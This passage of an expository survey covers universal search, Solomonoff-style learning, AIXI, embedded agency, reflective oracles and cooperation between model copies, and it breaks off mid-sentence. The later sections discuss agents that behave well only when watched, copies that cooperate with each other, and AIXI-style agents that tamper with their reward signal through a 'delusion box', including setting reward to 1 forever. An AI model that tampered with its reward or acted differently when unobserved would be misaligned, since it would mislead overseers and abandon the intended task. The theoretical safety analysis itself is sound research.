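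The checker has to be fast because the search runs it on many candidates. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two large matrices. If checking a product takes about as long as computing it, checking many candidates is slower than just computing the product.

### Replacing the multiplier with a search for proofs

Hutter's own algorithm checks programs instead of answers. The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. Three processes then run side by side:

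- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It keeps a program if it finds a proof that the program always gives the specified answers within a stated time bound.
- The second, also with 10%, computes these time bounds for the current input.
- The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches programs when a better one turns up.

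The total time on input x is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where p is any program with such a proof, t<sub>p</sub>(x) is its time bound, and time<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>(x) is the time it takes to compute that bound. The constants d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> do not depend on x. The 5 comes from the schedule. Restarting with doubled limits can take up to four times as many steps as the program needs, and the process that runs it has only 80% of the time.

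Levin's search never gives the right program more than its tiny share of the running time. Hutter's algorithm spends most of its running time on a program once it has identified that program as the best, which removes the large multiplier. The two constants now include the extra steps. The constant c<sub>p</sub> covers the search for the proof and doubles with every extra bit of proof. Finding a proof of only 200 bits, or about 25 typed characters, takes more than 10<sup>66</sup> steps. The algorithm can store the proofs it has found, so it needs to do this search only once.

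The other constant, d<sub>p</sub>, matters for every new input. If the program is 40 bits long and the formula for its time bound is 20 bits long, d<sub>p</sub> is about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, each step in computing the bound then adds over 1,400 years. The factor of 5 therefore matters only for computations that would take thousands of years anyway. Hutter wondered whether searching for programs that are fastest on very large inputs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size.

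The algorithm consists of the problem's specification and a fixed amount of extra code. If the specification is the shortest one, the algorithm is therefore close to the shortest program for the problem, and it still has the speed guarantee.

The need for proofs excludes many useful programs. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), a problem is "well-defined" in Hutter's sense if its solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time bounds that are quick to compute. Levin's search checks each answer, so it would accept a neural network that often finds prime factors. Hutter's algorithm would reject the network without a proof that it always works, and AIXI*tl* has a similar weakness. Hutter says the theorem is no help with poorly specified problems.

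Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, extended the idea to a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a description of its own code and hardware, and a formal measure of success. It rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now will achieve more than continuing to search with its current code. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the proof must account for the alternatives that further search might find. But the machine cannot make any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in its formal system. Practical successors test their rewrites rather than prove them useful. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score from 20% to 50% on part of a benchmark of real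 software bugs, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that such gains do not by themselves establish safety or improvement on tasks outside the benchmark.

### Solomonoff's proposal: learn shorter descriptions

Neither Levin's search nor Hutter's algorithm is practical for a solver that starts from nothing. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1985 conference paper that appeared online in 2013, Solomonoff (2013) proposed that the solver learn from the problems it has already solved. He replaced Levin's fixed share for each candidate with a probability that changes with experience. If a candidate has probability p and takes time t to produce and test, the search takes about t/p to find it. In Levin's schedule, a 40-bit program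 has a p of 2<sup>−40</sup>, so this bound matches Levin's.

The method tries candidates with the highest ratio of probability to time first. Suppose one approach has a 10% chance of working and takes an hour, while another has a 50% chance and takes 10 hours. Trying the quick one first takes 10 hours on average, and trying the slow one first takes 10.5.

One of Solomonoff's examples shows how learning helps. A solver has to work out algebraic notation from examples such as "35, 41, +: 76". It has seven instructions, three that fetch one of the inputs and four that do arithmetic. It needs the program "fetch the first input, fetch the second, add". If all seven instructions are equally likely at each of the three places, this program has a probability of 1/343. But solutions to such problems nearly always begin by fetching the first two inputs. A solver that has learned this only has to guess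 the operation, and has a one-in-four chance of being right if all four are equally common. Once it has also learned that the operation depends on the sign, it will usually be right the first time.

The solver learns by compressing its past solutions, giving short names to sequences of instructions that keep coming up. In his later paper, Solomonoff estimates the benefit. A solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> takes over 300 years to find. If compression halves the length of its description, the probability rises to 10<sup>−8</sup> and the search takes 1.7 minutes. A good compression program shrank a file of Lisp code by a factor of 6.33. Much of this came from shortening long function names, which doesn't speed up a search, but Solomonoff guessed that the code would still shrink by a factor of two or three without that.

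The order of the problems also matters. A teacher who knows a solution can calculate its t/p, which Solomonoff calls the "conceptual jump size", and can set easier problems first if the jump is too large. In 2002 Schmidhuber built a system that used a similar approach. After practising on a simpler task, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks.

Solomonoff warned against using powerful computers to make a poorly trained system solve hard problems, because its success would then come more from the hardware than from learning. His own system remained mostly a plan. By 1985 he had written only a program to compress text.

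### Measuring time for a model that reasons in text

Language models now provide the kind of probabilities that Solomonoff needed. A model trained on code and mathematics gives a sensible next line a much higher probability than a random one. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2026) extend Solomonoff's proposal to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A checker tests the answers, so Achille and Soatto don't need to settle whether such models approximate Solomonoff induction.

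They did need a new definition of running time, because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the length of a single attempt can be misleading. Suppose the task is to find a hidden 20-bit string, and the only method is to try all of the roughly one million possibilities. A program could guess the first 10 bits at random and try all 1,024 ways to complete them. Each attempt would take only 1,024 steps, but only one attempt in 1,024 would start with the right guess. Dividing the number of steps by the probability of a right guess gives about a million again, so guessing doesn't reduce the total work.

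Achille and Soatto call this ratio "proper time":

$$\tau=\min_h \frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)}$$

Here h is a piece of reasoning that leads to a solution, T(h) is its length, and ν(h) is the probability that the model writes it. The proper time is the lowest ratio of length to probability, T(h)/ν(h), among all such pieces of reasoning. If the piece with the lowest ratio has 1,000 tokens and the model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the proper time is 10 million tokens.

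A search can find a solution in roughly the proper time by always extending the unfinished text with the lowest ratio of length to probability. Letting every attempt run to its end can take much longer. If a model has a 1% chance of entering an endless loop, its average running time is infinite, although its proper time is hardly affected. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver on its own and needs a surrounding procedure to decide which attempts to continue.

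A simple procedure is to stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens and start again. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed within 2,000 tokens and 6% within 10,000. Each success then takes about 40,000 tokens on average with a limit of 2,000, but may take about 160,000 with a limit of 10,000. Nobody knows the best limit beforehand, but a standard schedule that mixes short and long attempts uses more tokens than the best limit would by at most a logarithmic factor.

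Achille and Soatto also prove that a language model can in principle be a universal solver in Levin's sense. The model must be able to carry out any program with at most a constant-factor slowdown, and it must have some chance of writing down each program. It can then guess a program and follow it. The proper time of the two steps together is at most the product of their separate proper times, which gives Levin's bound again, with an extra constant for the slowdown. The theorem does not show that today's models meet these conditions. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and the answer depends partly on whether a model has tools and external memory.

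### The speed-up from experience

Let ℓ(h) be the description length of a solution under the model, meaning the negative logarithm (base 2) of its probability, and let ℓ(h | D) be its description length after training on data D. Training reduces the search time from T(h) × 2<sup>ℓ(h)</sup> to T(h) × 2<sup>ℓ(h | D)</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=\ell(h)-\ell(h\mid D)=I(h:D)$$

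where I(h : D) is the information that the data and the solution share. When experience shortened the 40-bit solver to 20 bits, it supplied 20 bits of information and made the search about a million times faster. A hint in the prompt has the same effect, so ten relevant bits make the search about a thousand times faster. With a complete plan, only the time to carry it out remains.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this theorem follows from the definition of proper time by simple algebra. It is still useful, because anyone with access to a model can test it by measuring how much training raises the probability of a known solution and checking whether the search becomes faster by the same factor.

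There is a limit to how much information experience can supply. Suppose that a process q generates both the past solutions and the new one, each independently. The past solutions are then informative about the new one only through what they reveal about q, so

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})\;\le\;K(q)$$

up to small terms. If q has a 30-bit description, no amount of training can make the search more than about a billion times faster.

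The universal prior is an extreme case. Its definition takes only a few lines, so a solver that already uses it gains almost nothing from past solutions that it generated. This is consistent with the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose networks learned from the output of random programs, because those networks did not start with the universal prior.

Achille and Soatto conclude that learning saves the most time when the process behind the data is complex. There is little to know about a simple process, so knowing it can save only a limited amount of search. This is consistent with Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which gives better guarantees for simple processes. The theorem limits how many errors a predictor makes while it learns, and a simple process is quick to learn.

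Human writing doesn't seem to have a fixed limit of this kind. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that two neighbouring passages of n tokens share grows in proportion to n<sup>β</sup>, with β at about 0.8 for natural language. Achille and Soatto explain this with a model world that contains endlessly many facts. Texts mention a few of these often, like the colour of the sky, and most very rarely, like one man's house number. If training data and solutions both come from such a world, then for n training tokens

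$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})\approx T^{\beta}-\beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}$$

apart from a constant factor. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, going from a billion to a trillion training tokens would add about 95 bits if that factor is 1. That would make the search about 10<sup>28</sup> times faster.

These numbers show how the formula behaves and are not forecasts. The formula assumes that training and test data come from the same source and that the model remembers every useful fact the first time it appears. Achille and Soatto concede that neither assumption is realistic. One of their examples also seems to contain an error. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens, because the data should grow as the solution length to the power of 1.25. But their formula for the exponent, 1/(1 − β), gives 5, so solutions ten times as long would need 100,000 times as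 much data.

Experience can also shorten the reasoning itself. A mathematician who often repeats the same steps turns them into a named theorem, and a model can call a tool instead of working through a long calculation token by token. Memorising many facts and shortcuts helps, even if they don't apply everywhere. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that remembers how fast a feather falls. The rule is wrong in a vacuum, but the animal can use it at once, while the correct physics might take too long to work out.

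### When computing replaces insight

Suppose an untrained search would take 2<sup>60</sup> steps. Training has to supply 30 bits of information if the time limit is 2<sup>30</sup> steps, 10 bits if it is 2<sup>50</sup>, and none if it is 2<sup>60</sup>. With unlimited computing power, a system could get a perfect score on every problem that has a checker without learning anything from experience. Achille and Soatto call such a system a "savant". In a February 2026 talk at Princeton, *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Soatto warned that beyond a certain point, more resources may improve a model's scores while it learns less.

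They recommend penalising time during training, which many developers already do to save money, and measuring success per unit of computing. A plot of accuracy against model size can't distinguish a system that has learned more from one that searches longer.

The savant is a limiting case, and real systems are probably far from it on hard problems. Each doubling of computing power replaces only one bit of learned information, so a thousandfold increase replaces about ten bits. A proof of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100 contains up to about 6,600 bits, so unless a very short program prints it, extra hardware can replace only a tiny part of the knowledge needed to find it. The warning applies more to puzzles with few possible answers and to problems that a trained model can already nearly solve.

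### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas, because computers can check proofs. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

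The theorem is about the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but the two proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

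Blind search is very unlikely to explain these proofs. Even if the new ideas in a proof took only 200 bits to describe, an untrained search would need about 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. In that case, by Achille and Soatto's theorem, the models must have drawn most of those bits from training or prompts. But the theorem is only about the number of bits, so it can't be used to tell a deep new idea from a skilful combination of published techniques.

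VP ≠ VNP also illustrates a limit of universal search. Levin's method is as fast as the best program for a problem, up to a constant factor, but it cannot find a fast program where none exists. Because VP ≠ VNP, no search will find a way to compute the permanent of every large matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications.

A benchmark gives better evidence of generality than a single theorem. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. A model that takes this test can't keep submitting answers until one passes, so it also has to judge its own work. The score doesn't account for computing time, so the rise could come from more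 learning, longer searches or both.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank had a more mixed result. An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables, and its rank is the number of independent rational solutions it has. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, but that they used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A new record is easy to check, because 32 independent solutions establish a rank of at least 32.

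Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more curves cannot settle the question. Each record shows only that ranks go at least that high, and if there is a limit, a search for a curve beyond it will run forever without showing that no such curve exists. Lean could check a proof either way, but nobody has found one. So a checker makes it possible to search for a solution, but the search may still be too hard for the best current models.

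These results show that systems trained on a wide range of material can solve many different mathematical problems, including one that had been open for more than four decades. Solomonoff hoped for this kind of generality, in which experience with old problems speeds up the search for solutions to new ones. To tell how much of the progress comes from learning, researchers would need to know how many attempts and how much computing each success took, and how often the same effort failed.

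### Where no checker exists

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended question. Outside mathematics, that judgment is often the hardest part. Achille and Soatto restrict their theory to problems with a known checker or scoring rule, and leave out those where the solver has to learn what counts as a good answer. They also assume that the solver can undo an attempt and start again, which is possible when running code in an isolated test environment but not when performing surgery.

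When a scoring rule has no known best score, the solver also has to decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto use a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose that another attempt deducts 0.05 points from the final score and has a 20% chance of scoring 0.9. It is worth making if the best score so far is below 0.65, because at 0.65 the expected gain, 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.65), equals the 0.05 deduction. But applying the rule requires a forecast of how well the next attempt will do, so the solver again depends on a learned predictor.

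A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers can be worse than a slow one. Suppose a checker accepts one bad answer in a million. A search for a 40-bit solver may go through about a trillion programs, so if most of them print bad answers, around a million of these will pass, and the first answer to pass will almost certainly be wrong. If experience shortens the solver's description to 20 bits, the search goes through only about a million programs and lets through about one bad answer on average. Learning therefore makes the search faster and less dependent on a perfect checker. But for a question such as whether a new law will do more good than harm over fifty years, nobody has a checker even this good, and a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that its answer to such a question will be right.

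## When the agent is part of the world it predicts

A search for proofs can try a trillion candidates because a bad one doesn't harm the computer running the search. An agent that acts in the physical world can damage the computer it runs on. A robot's processor sits inside the robot, for example, so a careless action can overheat it, soak it or break it in a fall. Such an agent is embedded, which means that the computer running it is part of the world it acts on.

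AIXI's hypotheses don't include any world that contains a working AIXI. Every environment on its list is computable, at least in the weak sense that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, but AIXI is not. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to a world with AIXI in it. AIXI*tl* has a similar problem because it runs a huge number of programs before each action, and none of them has enough time to work out what AIXI*tl* will do.

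AIXI also treats its actions as coming from outside the world, because its hypotheses describe only the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her.

### The anvil

Critics of AIXI have long worried that a robot it controlled might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Rob Bensinger sets out the case in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which he presents his own and Eliezer Yudkowsky's view to Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

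Bensinger mainly argues that AIXI predicts a stream of percepts and has no reason to expect the stream to stop. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil lands. If it has learned about its camera, it might even expect to see better without the lens.

Xia proposes adding programs that halt, or a special symbol for death. Bensinger replies that a program that reproduces the agent's whole past and then stops is longer than one that reproduces it and continues. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning in implausible ways. They might give up on toast, but they would be unlikely to conclude that the universe will end if they try again.

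The objection understates what AIXI can represent. Its list already includes programs that stop printing at some point, and Cole Wyeth notes that the theory treats the end of the percepts as a reward of zero forever. The dispute is about how much weight AIXI gives such programs. If "everything stops when the anvil lands" takes 20 bits more to state than "everything goes on", AIXI starts with odds of about a million to one against stopping. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so experience before then doesn't change those odds.

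People learn about death by seeing others die or suffer brain damage and drawing conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot do this, because it has no hypothesis in which it is one of the beings it observes. Even if two identical AIXIs met, neither could apply what it learned about the other's computations to its own.

### Can rewards teach it?

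Xia also suggests lowering the agent's reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger thinks this could fail in several ways. The agent would learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would have no reason to avoid a danger it expects them to overlook. It might also notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, and approach a cliff when nobody is around.

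Small punishments also don't teach the agent to fear a permanent loss. Suppose it earns 0.5 points per step, has 1,000 steps left, and sees a 1% chance that the bottom of the cliff pays 1 point per step. If it thinks the worst outcome is three steps without reward, the chance of higher reward is worth 5 points and the expected loss is about 1.5, so it jumps. If it understood that the likely outcome was no reward ever again, the expected loss would be 495 points and it would stay put. A punishment could have the same effect only if it were about as large as all the reward the agent could hope for, and then fear of that punishment might dominate everything it did.

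Wyeth is more optimistic. His sequence of posts *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that researchers should make such complaints rigorous within the theory, and he expects that many of the problems can be fixed or won't arise in practice. He points out that anyone who builds AIXI into a robot has to decide where its rewards come from, and could let sensors in its body lower the reward when damage is near. The agent would receive these pain signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved. Sensors work when nobody is watching, so they deal with the unattended cliff, but they don't help with a danger that gives no warning.

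A commenter replied that people who cannot feel pain do things much like dropping an anvil on their heads. Some have blinded themselves, or died jumping off roofs to impress their friends. This supports using pain signals, but it also weakens Bensinger's argument. People don't drop anvils on themselves, and he takes this as a sign that they reason about themselves as physical things, but much of their caution may come from pain.

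### Learning from a magnet

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, because people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. Wyeth disagreed for some time, until they found that they were filling a gap in AIXI's definition differently. The definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced, but not what it does after an action it would not have chosen, such as one that an electrode in its circuits forced on it.

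If AIXI filled the gap in the obvious way, by taking the recorded history as it stands, it would never find out that its own decisions depend on hardware. Wyeth compares this approach to watching a foolish friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. You can learn about the game from what happened on the screen, but you learn nothing about its rules from the friend's odd choices. AIXI would see forced actions as more of these odd choices.

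In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores its recorded actions. At each step it works out, from its percepts alone, what it would have chosen at every earlier step, and puts those choices in the history instead. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near one of its circuits, so that its arm moves left whenever it decides to move it right. Under the obvious definition, the history contains the action "left" followed by the sight of the arm moving left, so nothing looks unusual. Wyeth's definition puts "right" before the same sight, and after a few trials the best short explanation is that the magnet reverses the arm. The agent can then infer, from the same physics that explains the magnet, that an anvil would disrupt it more severely and permanently.

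Wyeth proved that if some computable process corrupts this agent's actions, the agent receives any given sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as an ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules include the corruption. It therefore copes with the corruption as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of its environment.

This answers Bensinger better than punishment does, because the agent learns about the magnet as it would about any other physical effect, and nobody has to press a button. But engineers have to tamper with the agent gently before it encounters an anvil, and it has to be able to see what its body does. Observing that computers exist may not be enough for it to conclude that it is a physical process. The theorem also assumes exact calculation. Wyeth thinks an approximate version might mistake its own past errors for interference and seek more computing power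 to reduce them, but he has not been able to prove this.

### Joint AIXI

Another way to put the agent into its world is to let each hypothesis generate the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, then uses the predicted percepts to plan for the most reward. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

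The agent's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than anything on its list, so Solomonoff's theorem guarantees nothing about the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use about the simplest environment possible, where each percept repeats the action just before it. Even so, some sequences of actions make the predictor give the correct percept a probability that falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, infinitely often. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero, while AIXI's usual mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

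Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the fault. The probability of the correct percept then approaches 1 in every computable environment without randomness, whatever the actions are. Since rescaling is enough, the missing probability must have gone to the possibility that the sequence was about to end, rather than to wrong percepts. So in this case the predictor assigns too much probability to the end of its experience, which is the opposite of what Bensinger feared.

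The result does not show that joint AIXI would fail in practice. The harmful sequence of actions has to be incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also don't know whether the repair works in environments with randomness, though they think it unlikely. None of their theorems shows any version of AIXI destroying itself, so the anvil story is plausible but unproven.

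### Two agents that must model each other

An agent's place in the world matters even when its hardware is safe, because other agents may be trying to predict it. Suppose A and B play a game repeatedly. Each has a list of strategies the other might follow, and plays its best response to what it believes. A's best response depends on A's whole list and may well be a strategy that isn't on B's list. B can add it, but that changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best response, which A now has to add. The cycle ends only if the lists already contain the best responses to the beliefs that A and B form from them. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies with this property.

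Small solutions are easy to find. One, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the list of strategies that cooperate up to some round, or forever, but defect permanently once anyone defects. A player who is nearly sure that the opponent will defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, which is also a strategy on the list. But the list covers only one known game and leaves out almost everything a real opponent might do.

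The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer named the condition in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players who satisfy it in a repeated game end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Later theorems suggested that no rich class of strategies could satisfy the condition, but researchers found the first such class in 2015.

### An oracle that can flip a coin

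The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions beyond the reach of ordinary programs. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that very oracle. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, its answer is

$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } T \text{ outputs 1 on } x \text{ with probability above } p\\ \text{no} & \text{if that probability is below } p\\ \text{yes or no at random} & \text{if it equals } p\end{cases}$$

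Some programs never finish, so their probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The oracle then answers as if the missing probability belonged to one output or the other.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. Answering yes 70% of the time doesn't work either, because the program then outputs 1 only 30% of the time, and the oracle should always have said no. The only consistent answer is a fair coin flip. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

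An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V(a) − V(b)) and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. If V(a) is 0.8 and V(b) is 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random.

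In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tried to predict the other by running its program, A would simulate B simulating A, and so on without end, so neither would ever move. With a reflective oracle, each player instead asks the oracle about the other's choice. If A's choice were predictable, B would exploit it and A would want to change, so the oracle's answers are consistent only if each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

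### Approximating the solution

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Bayesian players with such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any computable repeated game that they know. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to choose each side about half the time, without being instructed to randomise.

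If the players don't know the game, plain Bayesian planning isn't enough, because an agent may stop exploring too early. Players can instead use Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on one randomly chosen hypothesis. Then, for any tolerance ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of its best response approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that the others exist.

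Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and so are these strategies, but AIXI as Hutter defined it is not. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents.

But the solution is delicate. One of the earlier impossibility theorems adds a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to every payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. The theorem does not apply to reflective oracles because the class of games is countable, and because the oracle has freedom in how it handles programs that never finish, which lets it make two values exactly equal. The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to see how an engineer could rely on it.

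The players must also all use the same oracle, and many are possible. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with an oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent has a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike in Self-AIXI, the agent's actions can change its beliefs about its environment as well as about itself, so its choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

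When two agents already know they are copies of each other, this reasoning can lead them to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also study copies who have to discover they are alike. In their version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The players repeat the game but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation.

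If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting, because the copy will do the same. If it is not a copy, cooperating earns 1 point less, whatever the other player does. An agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. After k rounds in which both have defected, that probability is

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

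where α is the prior probability of a copy and m<sub>k</sub> is the probability that an unrelated strategy would have defected k times in a row. Suppose α is 10%. Suppose also that 5% of unrelated strategies, by weight, always defect, and that each round of defection rules out half of the rest.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that an unrelated strategy fits | Probability of a copy | Next move |
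|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 53% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 29% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round. The probability of a copy then jumps to 79%, because an unrelated strategy would probably not have switched at the same moment. Both agents cooperate from then on. This outcome depends on the prior. If 20% of unrelated strategies always defected, the probability of a copy would never rise above 36% and the agents would defect forever.

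Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours cooperation. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more, while describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. The researchers also prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

An agent can cooperate with its copy without seeing itself as part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent will do so if it gives enough weight to an environment in which the other player's move always equals its own. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues think it is hard to justify giving that environment much weight. But "repeat the last action" is a very short program, so AIXI might also cooperate with its copy because of this false belief.

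The framework's general guarantee is weak. Agents whose beliefs satisfy the grain-of-truth condition converge to behaviour that is nearly an equilibrium relative to those beliefs. However, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies an equilibrium in this sense. An agent that wrongly expects disaster if it deviates from its policy will never deviate, and so will never discover its mistake, as with AIXI's dogmatic priors.

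The construction is also incomputable, because it relies on a device that no program can replace. Meulemans and colleagues offer two versions, one with a reflective oracle and one with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which can be queried only about the predictions of the agent's own mixture. The new device doesn't assign missing probability arbitrarily, but programs can query it only a limited number of times, so agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both devices provide a predictor that learns every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument shows that no program can do this.

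### What carries over to a practical solver

The mismatch in computability applies only to the ideal agent. A real agent is a program, so a world that contains it can be computable, and a universal list can in principle include that world. The fault in joint AIXI is also unlikely to matter in practice, because neural networks normally produce probabilities that add up to 1. A model trained on human writing can learn what happens to broken computers from the many texts about them, without encountering a magnet.

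No program can completely simulate itself faster than it runs, so a practical agent needs a rough model of itself. In the discussion of Wyeth's proposal, a commenter argued that a rough model is enough to predict the effects of damage but not those of a large upgrade. An agent would need abilities it doesn't yet have in order to know what a version of itself ten times as capable would achieve, especially if that version then upgraded itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases. Reflective oracles don't obviously help, since an agent with one already has unlimited computing power.

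How much the rest matters depends on the task. A theorem prover whose only output is text for a proof checker can ignore its hardware. A robot, or an agent that manages the servers it runs on, has to take its hardware into account, because later learning can't correct a fatal mistake. For such an agent, sensors, physical safeguards and prior knowledge about hardware seem more useful than a new definition of AIXI.

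Similarity between agents is likely to matter most when companies run many copies of one model, which can behave alike without a shared oracle or exact ties. It is an empirical question whether the copies would treat their own choices as evidence about each other, and whether this would be desirable depends on the game. Copies that work on the same project should cooperate. But two copies that set prices for rival shops also face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers would be better off if the copies defected.

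## What a universal agent would do to its reward signal

The device that produces an embedded agent's reward, and the cameras and wires that carry the reward to it, are part of the world the agent can affect. The agent may be able to raise its reward by interfering with this equipment instead of doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward tampering. AIXI has no built-in reason to avoid it, because its equation adds up rewards and counts a reward of 1 for winning at chess the same as a reward of 1 that the agent got by moving a wire.

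### The delusion box

According to LessWrong's *Delusion box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), turned this worry into a thought experiment. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a "delusion box" that sits between it and the agent's inputs. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The program can replace any observation before the agent receives it. At first the box lets everything through unchanged.

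Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to 1 forever, but can let all other information through |
| Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
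| Knowledge, meaning the number of hypotheses it can rule out, by weight | Does not use it consistently |

How soon the first two agents use the box depends on how likely they think it is that the box exists. Suppose that the reward-maximising agent earns an average of r̄ points per step by honest work. If the box exists, using it earns 1 point per step. If it doesn't, trying to use it may cost the agent up to 1 point per step. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

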